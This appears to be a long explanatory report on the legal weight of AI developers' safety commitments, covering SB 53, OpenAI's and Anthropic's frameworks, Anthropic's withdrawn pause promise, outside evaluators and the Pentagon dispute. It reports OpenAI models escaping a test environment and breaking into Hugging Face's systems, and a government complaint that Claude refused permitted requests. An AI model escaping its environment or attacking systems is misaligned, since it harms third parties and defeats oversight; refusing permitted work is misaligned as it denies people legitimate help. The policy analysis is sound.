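California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 over the model has been reported as of early December 2026.

Other states intervened that summer, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general, including those of Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania but not California, wrote to Altman on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

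The attorneys general drew their facts from press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's own post about the incident. They did not rely on OpenAI's published commitments or mention the Preparedness Framework, the White House pledges or the Seoul commitments. They suggested that the company might have broken several laws, including consumer protection and personal data statutes. A state can demand documents after a break-in without showing that the company broke a promise. But the material they wanted preserved includes OpenAI's safety policies for testing and its public statements about the incident, which a state would need to compare the company's words with its conduct. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its attorney general made public on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

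California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. OpenAI's assurances are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, that these statements were misleading, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

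The choice of older laws is understandable. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Before the bill passed, legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The Unfair Competition Law applies to misleading business practices of any size, so Bonta does not have to connect the attack to a possible catastrophe. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

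### OpenAI's new legal framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer clause it promised. In May 2026 it instead released a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

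The new document's sections on risk levels and safeguards contain no equivalent of the disputed clause. Its definitions of the two upper levels of hacking ability closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the commitments attached to them are weaker. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the new document, OpenAI agrees not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", which OpenAI determines, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently.

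OpenAI's practice has become stricter in at least one respect. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it reported that it monitors all of the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment, including during training and testing, and can interrupt dangerous activity. This is much closer to what the Midas Project wanted in February, although it came only after the Hugging Face attack.

The new framework soon led to another complaint. In September, The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework sorts models into risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had published no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework,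 which it called the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it some room, and it set none for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the framework covers. For hacking, a Preparedness rating gives much the same information as a tier. The complaint is strongest on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI says in the new framework that it currently estimates this risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of such assessments. The Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, but has no general rating for loss of control.

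### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, groups California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident rather than California's 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

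The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. This could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor checking whether a company had followed its framework would presumably have to decide every year what an unclear clause means. In California, nobody has to decide that unless the attorney general investigates.

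The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework, much as California's SB 53 requires, but the Code specifies more of the contents. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These maximum fines are far larger than those under SB 53.

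OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond what the Act required. By refusing, Meta avoided making a promise that regulators and campaigners could quote against it, but it must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Refusing to sign would not help it in California, where large developers must publish a framework.

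### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary promises before OpenAI did. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, as "our voluntary safety policy" (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares what the two documents cover, as described by Anthropic.

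| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To comply with SB 53 and other regulations | To set out what Anthropic believes best practice should be |
| Risks covered | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields such as AI development |
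| If Anthropic makes a material change | SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | SB 53 requires no explanation |
| If Anthropic breaks it | California can seek up to $1 million per violation | SB 53 sets no penalty for the breach itself |

The legal document is shorter than the voluntary RSP but covers hacking and manipulation, for which the RSP has no thresholds. Those categories probably come more from Europe than from California, since the EU Code lists the same four risks as both Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks. Only the RSP has a threshold for automated research, the point at which AI systems could do much of the work of building their successors.

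The split does make the legal promise clearer. Anthropic has identified the text that California can enforce, so the state need not argue over whether an aspirational sentence in the RSP was meant to bind the company. Anthropic can also set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty. The Indiana Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Wright* for not treating Wal-Mart's staff manual as the legal standard of care.

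Using a separate document for SB 53 also reduces Anthropic's legal risk if it breaks the RSP. Anthropic removed its promise to pause development from the RSP in February 2026, two months after it had designated the other document for SB 53. The split made little difference to that decision, because the law would have allowed the change in either document as long as Anthropic published a justification. The split matters more when a company breaks a commitment without changing the text, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing. If OpenAI had already moved its legal promise to another document by February, it could have answered that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary.

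The protection is limited because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. Anthropic has a good deal of freedom to depart from the RSP openly, but if it ignored the RSP while telling the public that it was following it, California could sue over the statement. State consumer protection law might also apply.

A court might also treat a document as a framework under SB 53 because of its contents, whatever the company calls it. The law defines a framework as documented procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the RSP arguably fits that definition. OpenAI could face the same argument, since it wrote that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", but no court has ruled on it.

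Although Anthropic has designated another text for legal purposes, critics still judge it mainly by the voluntary document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse its retreat on pausing and "restore credibility of commitments".

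## Anthropic's promise to pause: made in 2023, withdrawn in 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic publicly said it would stop training more powerful AI models if its safety work fell behind. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The change was legal, and Anthropic had warned from the start that the policy would develop. But the company had presented itself as the careful AI developer, so critics could quote its earlier statements against it.

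### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing the risk of catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. The more dangerous a model was, the stricter the safeguards it needed against misuse and theft.

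The promise to pause followed from this system. If Anthropic became able to build a model at the next level before it had the safeguards for that level, it would have to wait. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic was more emphatic in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to British government policy, where it called its "commitment to pause the scaling" of models perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

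The condition concerned Anthropic's own conduct and applied regardless of what its competitors did, except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions after consulting governments if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic retained the promise in the policy when it rewrote it in October 2024. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Versions 2.1 and 2.2, published in March and May 2025, repeat the sentence.

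These versions also explained how a pause would work. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model from use and would not train another model of equal or greater ability until its security was good enough.

However, a footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The company had therefore disclosed well before 2026 that it might change its rules in response to a reckless competitor, although few people outside the field would have read the footnote.

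Anthropic also changed the safeguards themselves. In version 2.1 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In version 2.2 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That may be right, but a promise to wait for safeguards is weaker if the company can relax them shortly before it needs them.

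### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and added a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But it turned the stricter standards for more dangerous models into recommendations that it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally".

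For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models even from well-funded state hackers and from their own senior executives. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical work on AI development, and test its models for dangerous behaviour. It sets out such plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and will grade itself on them.

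The table compares the conditions for a pause in each version.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause | What limited the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | When its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures | The framework would "evolve over time", and there was an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | When it could not put the required safeguards, or equivalent temporary ones, in place | Anthropic might lower the safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent protections |
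| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it had a clear lead, or when all relevant competitors had strong safety measures, and its own measures fell short | Both cases require a "highly capable" model and good evidence about competitors |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | In the same two cases, and it "would strongly consider" pausing in others | The same, with a narrower definition of "highly capable" |

Appendix A of the new policy contains the two remaining commitments to delay. The first requires Anthropic to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second requires Anthropic to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make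 such an argument. That delay lasts until Anthropic's safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers the case where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That is also the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second commitment would also be hard to trigger, because one secretive competitor could leave Anthropic without the evidence it needs.

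If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case and relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks competitors have already created, the policy requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report containing that argument. The Trust is an independent body with power to appoint directors.

Anthropic later narrowed its definition of a highly capable model. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the test to whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress that Anthropic would expect without it. In July, version 3.4 added that the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained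 before AI contributed much to the research, so the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has "proven difficult to operationalize". The changes still make the commitments in Appendix A harder to trigger.

Critics can hardly hold Anthropic to its promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic first added a statement like this in April and described that month's changes as "mostly clarificatory".

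### How OpenAI and Google deal with competitors

OpenAI and Google had already allowed for competitors' actions in their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework permits it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. But OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

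In a 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic's old footnote resembled OpenAI's exception, but its new policy is closer to Google's. This affects how critics can hold the company to its word. OpenAI's safeguards apply until it publicly invokes the exception, so critics can ask whether it has met the conditions. Under the new policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence about its competitors, and it decides whether that evidence is good enough.

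### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", meaning that one company acting alone cannot make the industry safe. It wrote that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping the company's model training would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

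This argument is serious, because a pause by one company might do little except send its customers to a less careful one. But Anthropic already had competitors when it promised to pause in 2023, and it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies. Several did publish frameworks, but OpenAI and Google left themselves room to respond to competitors.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before it had to pause under it. That is more honest than keeping the policy and ignoring it when it required a pause. But critics can reply that the company got credit for a demanding promise while it was easy to keep, and withdrew it when that seemed likely to change.

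### Whether anyone relied on it

The best evidence that Anthropic benefited from promises of this kind is Amodei's statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the people Anthropic hired had joined "because we were known for some responsible or positive practice". He added that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. He did not name the promise to pause, but Anthropic had called it perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

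An employee who turned down another job because of the promise would have some basis for a claim of promissory estoppel, but would struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable or caused a loss. Anthropic had written on the first page of the RSP that the framework would change. Employees with shares have also probably done well, since the company raised $81 billion in its public offering in November 2026.

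Governments may have relied on the promise in a looser sense. Anthropic offered the RSP to the British government as an example of what developers should do, and in May 2024 the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish similar frameworks. A legislator who thought companies would stop voluntarily had less reason to pass a law requiring them to. This reliance gives nobody a right to sue, but it may be the most important reason that withdrawing the promise was harmful.

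Anthropic signed the Seoul pledge, and a critic could argue that its new policy is inconsistent with that pledge because the company no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and that it did explain its change.

Anthropic's right to amend its policy is a good legal defence but a weaker answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Readers of the 2023 policy could expect Anthropic to revise its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but they had less reason to expect it to withdraw the promise to pause, which was the feature it had advertised most prominently.

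Even so, withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. Anthropic's openness let staff, customers and legislators respond to its actual policy, and made a deception claim over later conduct much harder to bring. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and trained a model without the required safeguards, it would have faced a dispute like OpenAI's over GPT-5.3-Codex, probably with less room to argue about what the words meant. But a company that can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient has not really bound itself. The policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but does not require a waiting period in which anyone could object.

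Anthropic withdrew the promise in the same month that it was defending another public commitment, its limits on military use, in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Reddit's lawsuit

A company's reputation for good conduct can also be used against it in a dispute unrelated to its safety promises. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had copied users' posts without permission to train Claude, in breach of Reddit's terms of use. Google and OpenAI had both paid Reddit for licences.

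Reddit began its complaint by portraying Anthropic as a company that publicly claims to be the white knight of the AI industry while ignoring any rule that gets in the way of its profits. But Reddit's legal claims, which include breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, do not depend on that contrast. A company that had never mentioned ethics could be liable for the same copying. The contrast is useful mainly for persuading a judge or jury that Anthropic acted cynically, and for attracting press coverage.

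According to Reddit, Anthropic said in 2024 that it had blocked its software from collecting data on the site, but its bots then visited Reddit more than 100,000 times. Because Reddit can check this statement against its server records, it is much more useful as evidence than the claim that Anthropic is a white knight, which no record could prove or disprove.

Anthropic denied the claims and moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright, which federal law governs. Reddit asked for the case to return to state court. No court is known to have decided whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges.

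### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, within four months of withdrawing its promise, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

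He proposed three steps, only one of which Anthropic could take alone. The first was for Anthropic to give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was following its safety practices and commitments. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. This would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

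Amodei published the essay on his personal website, but Anthropic adopted the commitment. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

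This promise is easier to check than the old promise to pause. METR either has access or does not, and it could tell the public if Anthropic withdrew that access. The arrangement may also expose Anthropic to more criticism over its other commitments, because an evaluator with inside access can find breaches that campaigners would never see.

### What the evaluators could publish

The essay's critics doubted that METR could seriously check Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

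Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, who sit alongside a bank's staff because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expected the relationship between Anthropic and its evaluators to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He expected evaluators who earned a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn to eventually apply for jobs there. He described Amodei's proposals as "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way", which is a fair description of what happened to the promise to pause.

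METR's first reports after it gained this access give both sides some support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published the second finding.

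The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for a company worried about a race. But redactions on that scale are hard to call narrow, and outsiders must take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

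METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This estimate does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold in the RSP's definition of a highly capable model. The definition also refers to a doubling, but Anthropic measures it against its fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution, and looks at its models' abilities as a whole.

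### A pause without a promise

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic had withdrawn its 2023 promise to hold back a model until its safety work caught up, but with this delay it did roughly what it had promised.

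Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier" and before the company uses that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also wants a law that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety measures had improved to match. That is close to the rule Anthropic once set for itself, but it would also bind competitors.

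Amodei did not restore the old promise. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This commitment depends on what Anthropic believes, while the 2023 promise depended on whether the company had put specified safeguards in place, which an outsider could at least try to check.

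A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished the initial training of one group of models and might spend the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. This is more plausible because the RSP lets staff report breaches anonymously and bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

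A false account of the delay would also be legally riskier than a few months earlier, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who could sue for securities fraud. Investors did not seem troubled by the delay itself. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, ABC News reported, although other news may have contributed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but said that at other times it does not. He disputed Amodei's claim that Anthropic can improve the industry by setting an example while it competes to build the most powerful models. In his view, even Anthropic's best practices are "still woefully inadequate", so competitors that copied them would still not be safe. He agreed with Amodei that new legislation should leave companies liable for the harm they cause, even if they comply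 with it.

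## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a usage restriction costs a government customer

In February 2026, the month it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic lost a government customer because it kept another commitment. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches a strike by itself. In response, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to protect government computer systems from sabotage. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic for keeping its commitment.

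### The two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That year Anthropic said it would relax its usage policy for some government agencies, but not its rules on designing or using weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for military work allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. But they had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

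The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to these rules, so the two restrictions were contract terms as well as published policy. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough, because existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. On weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The weapons reason is much like a manufacturer's warning about what its product can safely do, and Anthropic could drop that restriction if Claude improved. The surveillance reason is a judgment about what the law should forbid, and a government is more likely to resent such a judgment from a supplier.

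### From the demand to the designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude to offer the model on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That month Dario Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Newspapers soon reported the dispute.

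Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

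Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

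Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. It barred Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems, either directly or through another contractor. Yet on 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems.

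Hegseth relied on two laws. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged his use of them in two different courts, because Congress has reserved cases under one of the laws for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The government's case

The government's basic argument is that a supplier should not decide how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, told the D.C. Circuit that decisions about how to conduct a war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can put operations at risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

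The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions would have limited the military little in practice. But the Pentagon was still fighting for the right to do things it said it would not do, which suggests that the argument was about who decides how the military can use AI.

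Michael cited three incidents as evidence that Anthropic might be unreliable. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. And at a meeting in December 2025, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

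The first two incidents are weak evidence. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped it fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the military operation, and nobody has identified anything the company did to stop it. The third incident is more serious because, although Anthropic was offering flexibility, an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to calling a company for permission.

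### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut down Claude during an operation. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. According to Lin, that left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

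She found that the government distrusted Anthropic because the company had criticised it, and that the measures were therefore illegal retaliation under the First Amendment. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret security clearance. The Pentagon did not identify the company as a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

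Lin also doubted that officials really saw Anthropic as a threat. Hegseth had considered declaring its technology essential to national security only days before he called the company a danger. Later, the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities.

The designation also failed under the statute Lin was applying, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

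Lin's ruling does not protect a developer from losing a contract. She found the additional punishment of Anthropic illegal, but wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The September ruling for the Pentagon

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Congress enacted that law, section 4713 of the title on public contracts, in 2018. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to disrupt or deny its use.

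Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not think this required bad intentions. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company that builds its own limits into a product could be a supply chain risk even if it is fully open about them.

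Anthropic's descriptions of its safety work helped the Pentagon in court. The company trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and Katsas quoted Amodei's explanation that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic describes its training this way to reassure people that Claude will behave well, but the majority treated the training as one of the ways Anthropic restricts what Claude will do. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "admits" to encoding restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He also cited the dispute over the military operation, which he said had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. He warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to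 block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

This part of the reasoning is open to question because it treats two kinds of restriction as one. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making biological weapons. But the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The majority answered that Anthropic might build such limits into a future version.

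Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. By the majority's logic, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers unreasonably restrictive is a certain risk, not just a possible one. CCIA warned that the ruling could expose other technology suppliers whose licences limit how customers use their products. The concern seems fair because many software licences do this, but the Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary for national security and that milder measures were not reasonably available.

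### How both rulings can stand

The table compares the rulings.

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | Section 3252, on military systems | Section 4713, on government information technology |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, or otherwise manipulating a product |
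| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it before acting | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

Both rulings can stand largely because Hegseth used two laws with different definitions. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the government's argument that the designations are "distinct agency actions". Lin could not have cancelled the designation under section 4713, because only the D.C. Circuit may review it. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from courts in California.

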